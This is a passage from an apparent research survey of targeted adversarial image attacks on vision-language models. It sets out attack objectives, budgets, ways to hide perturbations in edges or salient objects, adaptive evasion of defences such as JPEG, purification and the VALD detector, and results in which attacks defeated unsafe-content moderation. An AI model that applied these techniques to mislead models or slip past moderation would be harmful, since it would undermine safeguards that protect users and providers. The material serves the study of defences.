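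This agrees with the classifier results and is good evidence that robust features transfer between the encoders of vision-language models. But VEAttack has no target image, so the experiment can't show that perturbations look more like a target when they transfer better. The targeted evidence comes from M-Attack, FOA-Attack and their main successors, which use ordinary encoders. Adding encoders and random crops clearly makes these attacks more successful on commercial models, but their developers did not measure whether this also makes the target easier for people to recognise.

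Even if attacks that leave visible shapes reliably succeeded more often, the shapes might not be the cause. Optimising a perturbation against an encoder that responds to the shape of spaghetti will tend to produce that shape, whether or not the victim model responds to it. Menn and colleagues' method of cutting up perturbations could help to test whether the shapes matter. Researchers could remove the recognisable shapes from one copy of an M-Attack image, remove an equal area of the perturbation elsewhere in a second copy, and submit both to a commercial model. If the two copies worked equally well, the shapes would be a by-product of the attack and not the reason it transfers.

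## How success falls when the perturbation must be harder to see

The simplest way to make an altered image less conspicuous is to lower the perturbation budget. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 68% of images with GPT-6 Astra at the usual budget of 16 levels, 44% at 8 and 13% at 4. On Grok 4.7 the rates were 100%, 98% and 57%, so how much success falls depends heavily on the victim model. The gain in stealth is harder to quantify, because the budget and the other usual measures of change only partly reflect what people see.

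### What the measures of change capture and miss

Attacks differ in how much of the budget they use. With a budget of 16 levels out of 255, AnyAttack's mean change is 13.8 levels, about 86% of the budget, and M-Attack's is 7.9 levels, about half. On the scale from 0 to 1 that papers often use for pixel values, the budget is 0.063 and the mean changes are 0.054 and 0.031.

Comparing AnyAttack and M-Attack at the same budget favors AnyAttack, because it changes the pixels more. Its mean change at a budget of 8 is 0.029, close to M-Attack's at 16. At those budgets, AnyAttack succeeded on 3% of images with GPT-6 Astra and 9% with Grok 4.7, while M-Attack succeeded on 40% and 95%. AttackVLM almost always fails, even though its mean change of 0.037 is larger than M-Attack's.

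The root-mean-square (RMS) change gives large changes more weight than the mean does. If one attack changes every pixel value by 4 levels and another changes a quarter of them by 16, both have a mean change of 4, but the RMS changes are 4 and 8. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the RMS change in decibels, with higher values for smaller changes. Neither the cap nor any of these measures depends on where the changes fall, so the outline of a plate and scattered grain can have the same values.

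The structural similarity index (SSIM) takes the surroundings into account. It compares the two images in small windows and averages the results. For a window whose average brightness stays the same, the score is

$$\text{SSIM}=\frac{2\sigma_{xy}+C}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C},$$

where σₓ² and σ_y² are the variances of the pixel values in the clean and altered windows, σ_xy is their covariance, and C is a small constant, usually 58.5 for values from 0 to 255. Suppose an attack adds random noise with a standard deviation of 9 levels to the harbour photograph. In a patch of sky with a standard deviation of 2 levels, the score falls to 0.45. On a gravel beach with a standard deviation of 40 levels, it stays at 0.98. This roughly matches human vision, since busy texture hides noise. But the final score is an average over the whole picture, so a clear noodle shape in one corner of the sky would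 hardly lower it.

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) feeds both images to an image-recognition network and measures the distance between their features at several layers. Its designers fitted the layer weights to people's judgements of which distorted images looked closer to an original. A lower score means a smaller difference. Like SSIM, LPIPS measures how different two images look overall, not whether a viewer can recognise spaghetti in the difference.

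### What a smaller budget costs

The sweep by Zhao and colleagues used 100 image pairs and a judge threshold of 0.3.

| Attack and budget (ASR) | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | Grok 4.7 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack, 4 | 4% | 8% | 6% | 24% | 9% |
| M-Attack, 8 | 23% | 18% | 12% | 75% | 47% |
| M-Attack, 16 | 40% | 40% | 24% | 95% | 88% |
| M-Attack-V2, 4 | 13% | 20% | 19% | 57% | 20% |
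| M-Attack-V2, 8 | 44% | 51% | 49% | 98% | 69% |
| M-Attack-V2, 16 | 68% | 64% | 58% | 100% | 94% |

M-Attack-V2's success rate falls by 2 to 25 points when the perturbation budget drops from 16 to 8, and by another 30 to 49 points when it drops from 8 to 4. People found images at 8 much harder to tell from clean ones than images at 16 were. No user study has covered a budget of 4.

It is uncertain how much the first reduction lowers success on the GPT-6 models. On GPT-6 Luna, success falls by 9 points in this sweep, but the drop would be 27 points if measured from the 76% that M-Attack-V2 scored in the main October comparison. The second reduction lowers success on every model by enough to be distinguishable from this variation.

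On Grok 4.7, the success rate also understates how much the attack weakens. It is nearly the same at budgets of 16 and 8, but the share of answers containing all the target's keywords falls from 50% to 40%, then to 15% at a budget of 4. A smaller perturbation can still make the model name the target's general subject but omit the details.

M-Attack-V2 partly compensates for a smaller budget by using a larger share of it. Its mean change is 9.9 levels at a budget of 16, 5.9 at 8 and 3.3 at 4, so when the budget falls to a quarter, the mean change falls only to a third. AnyAttack cannot do the same because it already uses most of its budget at 16. At a budget of 8, it succeeded on at most 9% of images with any of the five models.

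### Moving along a curve and shifting it

Success falls as the budget shrinks, but a better attack can reach the same success with less change to the image. M-Attack-V2 at a budget of 8 did at least as well as M-Attack at 16 on four of the five models, with a mean change of 5.9 levels instead of 7.9. On the fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, it still needed the larger budget. The advantage was also smaller at lower budgets. At a budget of 4, M-Attack-V2 fell short of M-Attack at 8 on GPT-6 Astra, Grok and Gemini.

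At a budget of 8, M-Attack succeeded on 12% of images against GPT-6 Luna, while M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 49%. M-Attack's results alone would have made that budget look nearly useless, which would have supported the claim that attacks must be visible to work.

### How 0-Attack shifts the curve

0-Attack, from September 2026, shifts the curve again while using the same three CLIP encoders as M-Attack and FOA-Attack. Like PRAF-Attack, it matches features from layers before the last one. It chooses the layers with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two layers place the same pictures close together. For each layer, one writes the features of n pictures in a table with a row per picture and subtracts the average of each column. For two such tables X and Y,

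$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F},$$

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If each layer produced a single number per picture, this would be the squared correlation between the two layers. CKA can also compare layers of different widths, which makes it possible to compare a surrogate with a victim.

*One Attack to Fool Them All* applied this measure to 1,000 captioned photographs and the last five layers of several models. CLIP's image and text encoders agreed across a block of late layers, and some earlier pairs in that block agreed at least as well as the final pair. The largest CLIP surrogate also resembled the open model InternVL-3.5 more closely at some earlier layers than at the last. 0-Attack therefore matches the summary tokens of the last 15 image layers in that surrogate and the last 4 in each of the other two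 surrogates.

At each step, 0-Attack also switches off a small random share of the values inside the encoders, a technique called dropout. The upper limit on that share rises during the attack, from 5% to 10% in the two smaller encoders and from 10% to 15% in the largest. The perturbation therefore has to work on many slightly different versions of each encoder.

The attack then scores each encoder on ten pairs of crops. The image score is the similarity between the altered image and the target. The text score is the altered image's similarity to a caption of the target minus its similarity to a caption of the clean image. 0-Attack minimises

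$$\mathcal{L}=-\mu_v+\lambda_v\sigma_v^2+\alpha\big(-\mu_t+\lambda_t\sigma_t^2\big),$$

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the scores over all encoders and crops, v marks the image scores and t the text scores. The weights λ and α control how much the variances and the captions count.

Suppose one perturbation gets an image score of 0.6 on all three encoders and another gets 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Both have a mean of 0.6, but the variances are 0 and 0.06. With a λ of 1, the image part of the loss is −0.60 for the first and −0.54 for the second, so minimizing the loss favors the perturbation that works equally well on all three. The second perturbation's score of 0.9 may come from a quirk of one encoder.

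The table gives average success rates on six commercial models, at a threshold of 0.5 where the previous sweep used 0.3.

| Attack (average ASR) | Budget 8 | Budget 12 | Budget 16 | Mean change at 8 | Mean change at 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 12.2% | 29.7% | 39.7% | 5.3 levels | 8.7 levels |
| FOA-Attack | 14.7% | 34.3% | 46.2% | 5.3 levels | 8.8 levels |
| M-Attack-V2 | 33.2% | 55.7% | 69.2% | 5.9 levels | 10.0 levels |
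| MPCAttack | 34.3% | 60.2% | 69.7% | 6.0 levels | 10.6 levels |
| 0-Attack | 47.7% | 67.3% | 81.4% | 5.7 levels | 9.4 levels |

0-Attack at a budget of 8 slightly outperforms FOA-Attack at 16. If success rises evenly between the tested budgets, M-Attack-V2 and MPCAttack would need a budget of about 10 or 11 to match 0-Attack at 8. 0-Attack changes the pixels less than M-Attack-V2 and MPCAttack do at every budget, so its gain does not come from larger changes.

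0-Attack's success rate still falls steeply on some models as the perturbation budget shrinks. On Kimi K2.5, it succeeded on 80% of images at a budget of 16, 67% at 12 and 25% at 8. On GPT-5.4, the rates were 77%, 64% and 52%. The results at 8 and 12 are all whole percentages, which suggests they come from 100 image pairs. Those at 16 come from the main test, which used 1,000 pairs, so the choice of images may explain some of the difference between 12 and 16.

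Tests of the components have the same weakness, but the differences are large. Removing the captions lowered average success at a budget of 16 from 81.4% to 64.2%, and removing dropout lowered it to 71.2%. Removing both dropout and the additional image layers lowered it to 60.7%. The late layers therefore help, as they did in PRAF-Attack, but the captions seem to contribute more.

0-Attack was also tested on tasks other than description. In a moderation test, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had to decide whether a picture contained a given kind of unsafe content. The attack reduced detection from 76.3% to 9.1% with GPT-5.5 and from 65.7% to 1.0% with Claude. This test is easier for the attack in one respect than the usual task, because the model only has to miss the unsafe content, not report the target. In a question-answering test, average accuracy on six models fell from 60.7% to 16.1%. The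 drop shows that the attack disrupts answers about the clean image, but not how often those answers follow the target.

Lowering the budget an attack needs does not necessarily make it less visible by the same amount. 0-Attack's perturbations reportedly contain cleaner outlines of the target than those of older attacks, and a coherent outline at a budget of 8 could be easier to recognise than scattered noise at 16. A user study of 0-Attack could settle this, but the paper reports only pixel measures and example pictures.

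### Hiding the change instead of shrinking it

Some attacks try to put the change where people are less likely to notice it. AdvDiffVLM, a targeted attack from 2024, uses a diffusion model, which generates a picture by removing noise in many small steps. As Zhao and colleagues explain, it builds feature matching into this process and smooths the guidance from several surrogates. The altered picture can then take on new texture instead of added grain. AdvDiffVLM also uses masks to spread the target's content over the image. Its developers tested it on commercial models, including GPT-4V. The process has no fixed pixel cap, so AdvDiffVLM does not fit naturally on the budget curves above.

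*Forbid Your Attention* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead confines the perturbation to edges. A Fourier transform describes a picture as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). The phases hold most of the information about outlines. When Liu and colleagues combined the phases of one picture with the amplitudes of another, four open models followed the picture that supplied the phases in 86 to 89% of cases.

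Their attack rebuilds the clean image with every amplitude set to 1, which leaves mainly edges. It then changes only the strongest fifth of these pixels, each by at most 8 levels. Edges are a sensible place to hide noise, as the SSIM example shows. Liu and colleagues report the following quality scores at a budget of 8.

| Attack | LPIPS (lower is better) | SSIM (higher is better) | PSNR | Pixels changed |
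|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 0.074 | 0.978 | 39.8 dB | 100% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 0.068 | 0.981 | 40.9 dB | 100% |
| FOA-Attack | 0.061 | 0.984 | 41.7 dB | 100% |
| Edge-confined attack | 0.045 | 0.991 | 44.3 dB | 24.7% |

Much of the improvement is to be expected when three quarters of the pixels are left unchanged. The scores for the other attacks are also hard to reconcile with those in other papers. A PSNR of 39.8 decibels corresponds to an RMS change of 2.6 levels, but Zhao and colleagues measured 5.1 for M-Attack at the same budget, and 0-Attack's developers measured 5.9. Both teams also found that M-Attack-V2 changes the image more than M-Attack does, but in these scores M-Attack-V2 appears to change the image less.

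The edge-confined attack targets a label or a sentence, whereas M-Attack targets a photograph. On five older commercial models, it produced the chosen words in 49 to 57% of ImageNet tests, compared with 32 to 39% for FOA-Attack. However, Liu and colleagues allowed up to 100 queries to the victim model per image, while FOA-Attack is designed to work without any feedback from the victim. Perturbations computed on BLIP-2 transferred to two other open models without further optimisation, with success rates of 75% and 71%. The commercial results don't show whether perturbations would transfer to the commercial models without queries.

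In the component tests on BLIP-2, with full access to the model, confining the perturbation to edges raised success from 47% to 74%. This is puzzling because any perturbation confined to edges is also a permitted perturbation of the whole image, so a perfect search over the whole image would do at least as well. The gain must come from how the optimisation proceeds, and a better optimiser might remove it.

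Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, concentrate the perturbation on the things that a caption mentions. Their attack is untargeted. GPT-4o captions the clean image, and a method called Grad-ECLIP computes a map M of the pixels most relevant to that caption. The budget at pixel (i, j) is then

$$\varepsilon(i,j)=r\varepsilon+\frac{M(i,j)}{\sum_{x,y}M(x,y)}\,(1-r)\,\varepsilon R^2,$$

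where R is the width of the square image in pixels, r is 0.2 and ε is 8 levels. The value 8 is therefore an average. Suppose the boats fill a fifth of the harbour photograph and the map is 1 on the boats and 0 elsewhere. The background then gets a budget of 1.6 levels and the boats get 33.6, more than twice the usual cap of 16. If the boats filled half the picture, they would get 14.4.

The attack then moves the image's features away from the caption, from the clean image and from each object the caption names. With three CLIP surrogates and no queries, it changed the answers enough to count as a success on 80.0% of images with GPT-4o, 66.8% with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 81.7% with GPT-5.4. The best competing untargeted attack reached 64.3%, 58.5% and 63.7%.

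This design may work against stealth, because people also tend to look at the main objects. The evidence that different models rely on the same regions is also modest. The most important fifth of the patches for LLaVA and the most important fifth on the caption-based map had an overlap of 0.22 (shared area divided by combined area). Two random choices would overlap by about 0.11, as did the patches for LLaVA and a plain CLIP encoder. The caption-based map is a better guide than CLIP's own attention, but it still misses most of the patches that matter to LLaVA.

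### What an attacker can do when the victim is known

A transfer attack has to insert the target's content and make the perturbation work on an unknown model. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, removed the second requirement. Their attack, TokRA, has full access to the open model Qwen3-VL and matches every visual token that its language model receives to the token at the same position in the target:

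$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\big(f_s^{(i)}(x_{\text{clean}}+\delta),\,f_s^{(i)}(x_{\text{target}})\big).$$

Here N is the number of token positions. S contains four sets of visual tokens because Qwen3-VL adds three more sets to early layers of the language model.

They tested 469 pairs of COCO photographs with an unusually strict criterion. An attack counted as a full replacement only if the model named the target as the main object, confirmed that it was present and denied that the original object was there, each in a separate conversation.

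| Budget | Model confirms the target is present | Full replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35.0% | 8.7% |
| 4 | 80.6% | 38.2% |
| 8 | 98.3% | 64.4% |

At a budget of 16, the full replacement rate reached 72%. Results were similar on Qwen2.5-VL, which has a different vision encoder, with a rate of 33.0% at a budget of 4. On short videos, TokRA achieved full replacement in 35.9% of cases when it could change each pixel value by only one level. On LLaVA-1.5, the optimisation did not converge in the 500 steps allowed.

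Full access to the model did not guarantee a successful attack. When an attack optimised the image to make Qwen3-VL output the target's name, the full replacement rate stayed at about 24% as the budget rose from 4 to 16. The attack often got the model to mention the target but not to deny the original object. By contrast, a targeted version of PA-Attack, which matches the features as a whole rather than position by position, got the model to deny the original object in 31% of cases at a budget of 16, but to name the target in only about 0.5%. Removing the original object and inserting the target are partly separate tasks, and an attack with a weak objective can fail at either even with a large budget.

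Many of TokRA's incomplete results mixed the target with the original image. At a budget of 4, the model confirmed the target in another 42% of cases but failed one of the other two questions. Even some full replacements kept part of the original scene. In one, the model described a photograph of a dog on sunlit stone steps as a tabby cat on the same steps.

### The cost of choosing a target and the cost of not knowing the victim

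The next table sorts four attacks, including the untargeted VEAttack, by what the attacker wants and knows.

| | Attacker has the victim's encoder or the whole model | Attacker has only surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong answer | VEAttack: effective at budgets of 2 to 4 | Grounding-driven attack: 67 to 82% on three commercial models, average budget of 8 |
| A chosen picture | TokRA: 38% full replacement at 4, 64% at 8 | M-Attack-V2: 13 to 57% on five commercial models at 4, 44 to 98% at 8 |

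When the attacker knows the victim model, a targeted attack needs a slightly larger perturbation budget than an untargeted one. VEAttack degrades answers at a budget of 2, and TokRA usually gets the target into the model's answers at 4. Both budgets are well below the 16 that most targeted transfer attacks use.

Not knowing the victim model seems to reduce success more than shrinking the budget does, at least on the GPT-6 models. At a budget of 4, only 4 or 5% of those models' answers to M-Attack-V2 images contained all the target's keywords, and at 16 only 15 to 21% did. The reduction looks much smaller on Grok 4.7, since over half the images met the looser success criterion at a budget of 4. Grok's encoder may resemble the surrogates more closely.

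The comparison with TokRA is only rough, because the models and the success criteria differ. TokRA's perturbations also reach the model at the exact resolution used to compute them, and Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar did not require them to work after resizing or compression. A commercial service may resize and compress the images it receives. Some of the drop in success that appears to come from not knowing the encoder may therefore come from not knowing how the service processes images.

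The budget is also only one factor in how visible a perturbation is. Only targeted attacks can leave visible traces of a target, but the need to transfer may also contribute to those traces. A targeted attack on a known model can exploit that model's quirks, so it may not need recognisable shapes.

Researchers could separate the two causes by running the same targeted objective on the same image pairs twice, once with full access to an open victim and once with surrogates only. They would scale both sets of perturbations to the same RMS change and ask people what they saw in the altered images. If people saw spaghetti only in the surrogate images, the need to transfer would be producing the visible shapes. If they saw it equally often in both sets, the choice of target would be enough to explain the shapes.

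## Whether compression, purification or detection stops the attacks

Saving an altered image as a JPEG barely weakens the best attacks on commercial models. Regenerating the image with a diffusion model almost stops them, but only at a strength that may also change what the picture shows. In the one direct test, detectors caught nearly all M-Attack images but also raised many false alarms.

### What compression and purification remove

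JPEG cuts an image into 8-by-8-pixel blocks and describes each block as a sum of 64 patterns, from uniform brightness to fine checks. It divides the strength of each pattern by a fixed step and rounds the result to a whole number. At quality 75, the usual steps for brightness range from about 5 for broad patterns to about 60 for fine ones.

Suppose an attack adds random grain with a standard deviation of 9 levels to a smooth patch of sky. The strength of each pattern then changes by about 9. If a fine pattern has a step of 50, any strength below 25 rounds to zero, so that part of the grain almost always disappears. An attack that brightens the whole block by 16 levels changes the strength of the uniform pattern by 128, which is 16 steps of 8, so the change survives. JPEG should therefore stop attacks that depend on fine grain but not those that depend on broader shapes.

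Diffusion purification first drowns the perturbation in random noise. DiffPure, a method from 2022, mixes the image x with noise η,

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\eta,$$

where ᾱ_t falls from 1 towards 0 as the number of noise steps t grows. A diffusion model trained on ordinary pictures then removes the noise step by step. It should restore what ordinary pictures contain, such as boats and water, and has little reason to restore an attacker's pattern.

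Zhao and colleagues tested purification with t = 25 and t = 75. On the common 1,000-step schedule, these settings add noise of about 12 and 32 levels. M-Attack-V2's root-mean-square change is about 11 levels, so the lighter noise is roughly as large as the perturbation and the heavier noise is about three times as large.

### Tests on older commercial models

The table gives Zhao and colleagues' results at a judge threshold of 0.3.

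| Attack and defence (ASR) | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack-V2, no defence | 99% | 67% | 97% |
| M-Attack-V2, JPEG at quality 75 | 97% | 68% | 82% |
| M-Attack-V2, light purification | 72% | 20% | 56% |
| M-Attack-V2, heavy purification | 7% | 6% | 8% |
| M-Attack, JPEG at quality 75 | 91% | 34% | 76% |
| M-Attack, light purification | 43% | 10% | 32% |
| M-Attack, heavy purification | 4% | 2% | 5% |

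After heavy purification, M-Attack-V2 does hardly better than AnyAttack, which scored 3 to 7%. These rates are probably close to what coincidental matches produce.

Success rates understate how much JPEG compression weakens the attacks. On GPT-4o, compression lowered M-Attack-V2's success rate by only two percentage points, but the share of images whose description contained all the target's keywords fell from 40% to 20%. The model still reported the target's general subject but left out some of the details.

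The attack fails after heavy purification, even though the broadest shapes in the perturbation probably survive. If a perturbation brightens an area of 8 by 8 pixels by 11 levels, noise of 32 levels averages out to about 4 levels over that area, so a good denoiser should keep most of the change. Those broad shapes alone therefore don't seem to be enough to fool the models.

### Tests on 2026 models

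All three victim models in that test are now old. In their paper on IAU-FOA, Jia and colleagues tested six defences on newer models: GPT-5.4 and 5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 3.5 Flash. They used 100 image pairs per model and a threshold of 0.5. They did not include diffusion purification, so their tests don't show whether its strong results on the older models hold for these newer ones.

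| Defence (average ASR on six models) | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 69.0% | 85.5% |
| JPEG at quality 75 | 55.7% | 64.0% | 80.3% |
| Fewer brightness levels | 50.8% | 60.5% | 77.8% |
| Total-variation smoothing | 49.5% | 56.7% | 73.7% |
| ComDefend | 37.0% | 39.3% | 61.8% |
| Median filter | 34.3% | 38.2% | 60.5% |
| DISCO | 29.7% | 38.2% | 58.7% |

The second defence reduces 256 brightness levels to 16. Total-variation smoothing flattens small variations but is designed to keep edges. ComDefend is a trained network that compresses the image, and DISCO is a trained network that purifies it.

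The median filter replaces each pixel value with the middle value of the 3 by 3 square around it. It works about as well as ComDefend and not much worse than DISCO. It erases isolated pixels and very thin lines, so the attacks that survive it must rely largely on wider patterns, which a person may or may not recognize as anything.

IAU-FOA still succeeds on more than half the images under every defence. Its training on brighter, darker and recoloured copies may make it more durable, but Jia and colleagues did not test the defences against a version without this training.

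### Why JPEG stops some attacks and not others

After JPEG compression, M-Attack succeeds against GPT-4o on 91% of images in tests by Zhao and colleagues, but on 60% in the FOA-Attack paper by Jia and colleagues. Much of this gap comes from the threshold for counting a success, which is 0.3 in the first paper and 0.5 in the second. Even without a defence, that difference in threshold changes M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o by 26 points.

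In tests by Jia and colleagues on GPT-4o, FOA-Attack succeeded on 75% of images after JPEG compression, 59% after median filtering and 61% after ComDefend. The rates for M-Attack were 60%, 39% and 35%. Jia and colleagues write that M-Attack's success rate falls below 10% under ComDefend, but their results show this only for the two Claude models, where the rate was already low without a defense.

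SGHA-Attack is the exception. Wang and colleagues tested it on open models with a perturbation budget of 8, and JPEG compression at quality 75 removed most of its success on several of the models.

| Victim and encoder patch size (targeted ASR) | No defence | JPEG | ComDefend | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser, 32 pixels | 89.4% | 77.1% | 56.0% | 27.2% |
| BLIP-2, 14 pixels | 94.7% | 27.4% | 24.3% | 18.5% |
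| LLaVA, 14 pixels | 96.4% | 38.1% | 18.0% | 11.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 14 pixels | 73.4% | 15.8% | 7.4% | 3.8% |

The smaller budget is one likely reason, because weaker patterns round to zero more easily. SGHA-Attack also lacks M-Attack's random crops, which probably also help a perturbation withstand other kinds of processing.

Patch size may also matter. JPEG weakened the attack by only 12 points on UniDiffuser, whose encoder has 32-pixel patches, but by 58 to 67 points on the three models with 14-pixel patches. AttackVLM shows the same contrast in these tests, falling from 72% to 51% on UniDiffuser and from 83% to 12% on BLIP-2. At least in Li and colleagues' magnified examples, perturbations computed on encoders with small patches contain finer detail, and JPEG discards fine detail. The models differ in other ways too, so this explanation needs a direct test.

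Removing the target also doesn't guarantee a correct description. After JPEG compression, BLIP-2 described SGHA-Attack's target for 27.4% of images, but the judge counted the model as fooled on 56.4%. The defence therefore turned the targeted attack into an untargeted one for many images.

### What purification costs on clean images

A defence is of little use if it spoils ordinary photographs. Noise of 32 levels hides perturbations, but it also hides small print, faint lines and distant objects, which the diffusion model has to fill in from what it has learned about other pictures. It might turn an unreadable shop sign into a different sign. Zhao and colleagues say that purification at t = 75 approaches regenerating the image, but they give success rates only for attacked images. Without the accuracy on purified clean images, we can't tell from their 7% whether heavy purification is a practical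 defence.

SmoothVLM, a milder defence, asks a model about several randomly masked copies of an image and picks an answer from the majority. In *VALD*, Kadvil, Fares and Tal (2026) scored the resulting captions by their similarity to captions written by people, with a maximum score of 1. On clean images, SmoothVLM lowered the score from 0.722 to 0.713 with LLaVA and from 0.723 to 0.702 with Qwen3-VL-4B. On M-Attack images, it raised LLaVA's score from 0.360 to 0.667. The benefit is large and the loss of accuracy small, but SmoothVLM takes 52.7 seconds per image, compared with 1.8 for LLaVA alone.

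### Detecting an altered image

VALD, the defence that Kadvil and colleagues propose, saves time by running its later steps only on suspicious images. It makes ten altered copies of each image by cropping, masking, blurring and JPEG compression, then compares their features with those of the original. Slight blurring should barely change the features of a clean harbour photograph, but if the photograph has been attacked, blurring may disable the perturbation and make the features resemble a harbour's again. If the average similarity is too low, the vision-language model describes the original and all ten copies. If the descriptions disagree enough, a language model combines them into one, keeping what most of them mention.

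| Victim model | M-Attack images caught | False alarms on clean images | Caption score on M-Attack images, without and with VALD |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 99.5% | 4.0% | 0.360, 0.673 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 99.7% | 4.6% | 0.261, 0.655 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 95.5% | 7.0% | 0.484, 0.689 |

Even with a false alarm rate of 4%, most of VALD's alarms could be false, because most images that people upload are clean. If one image in 1,000 carries an attack, a million uploads contain 1,000 altered images. VALD would catch about 995 of them but also flag about 40,000 clean images, so only 2.4% of its alarms would be right. That would be unacceptable for a service that rejects flagged images. VALD instead spends about 21 extra seconds on each flagged image to produce a new description, and clean images score as well with VALD as without it.

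*VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) reports far fewer false alarms, 27 in 100,000 normal images. Its detector combines scores based on several CLIP layers and uses a second classifier to check each alarm. It caught 99.97% of successful attacks in the test. At those rates, about 79% of the alarms in the example would be correct. But the test used PGD, the standard method of repeated gradient steps, and M-Attack's random crops could leave a different signature in the features.

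*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives some evidence that a detector can generalise to other attacks. Its detector, trained on PGD images, also separated clean images well from those produced by four other attacks. However, all five attacks were general-purpose ones, such as AutoAttack, rather than targeted transfer attacks like FOA-Attack.

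### Attackers who adapt

An attacker who knows the defence can compute a perturbation that survives it. Kadvil and colleagues treat M-Attack as a partial example of this, because it already optimises over crops. When VALD used only crops, LLaVA's caption score on M-Attack images was 0.359, no better than without a defence. Masking alone raised it to 0.687 and blurring alone to 0.707.

Blurring alone therefore beat the full mixture, which scored 0.673. Kadvil and colleagues still prefer the mixture because they don't assume they know which transformation an attacker has prepared for. This is sensible, but M-Attack came out before VALD and isn't designed to survive blurring or masking. A harder test would use an attack that averages the gradient over all of VALD's transformations at each step, as IAU-FOA does over changes in lighting. The complete failure of crops suggests that the 99.5% detection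 rate might fall against such an attack.

### Whether visible traces give the attack away

VALD depends on the perturbation being fragile. A target shape that is large and clear enough for a person to see might survive blurring and compression, so that all eleven descriptions agree on the wrong picture. Kadvil and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and give an example in which the model reported three motorcycles for most copies of a noisy photograph of two. Visible traces could therefore help a human moderator but hinder this kind of detector. The high detection rates on M-Attack images show that any traces in them seldom hinder VALD. To measure the effect, one could ask people which altered images show the target, then compare VALD's detection rates for those images and the rest.

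The model under attack sometimes detects that something is wrong with the image. Claude 3.5 described one SGHA-Attack image as a "glitchy" digital rendering, yet still reported the attacker's cat near a window. GPT-o3 also remarked on M-Attack-V2 images, but the attack still succeeded on 98% of them. Zhao and colleagues sort GPT-o3's responses into three groups: no reasoning about the image, simple reasoning, and zooming in. In one case, it enlarged the suspicious centre of an image and still gave an answer close to the target.

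Zooming in is a weak check against M-Attack-V2 because it produces an enlarged crop, and the attack optimises its perturbation to work on enlarged crops. The original M-Attack also concentrates its changes near the centre. If its successor does the same, zooming in on the centre may show the model more of the target. Blurring the image and describing it again would probably be a better check, judging by VALD's results with LLaVA.

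### Hardened encoders

A provider can also replace the vision encoder with one that resists perturbations. Kadvil and colleagues tested LLaVA with the robust encoder FARE. On M-Attack images, FARE raised the caption score from 0.360 to 0.517, recovering 43% of the drop caused by the attack, while VALD recovered 86%. FARE also lowered the score on clean images from 0.722 to 0.672, which would affect every user even if no one attacked the system.

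FARE may be weak partly because it was trained with a budget of 4 levels, far below M-Attack's usual 16. It did better against weaker perturbations, scoring 0.617 to 0.671. Training against larger perturbations might help, but could further lower accuracy on clean images. Publishing a hardened encoder also gives attackers a better surrogate, as Mei and colleagues' experiments with FARE and TeCoA showed.
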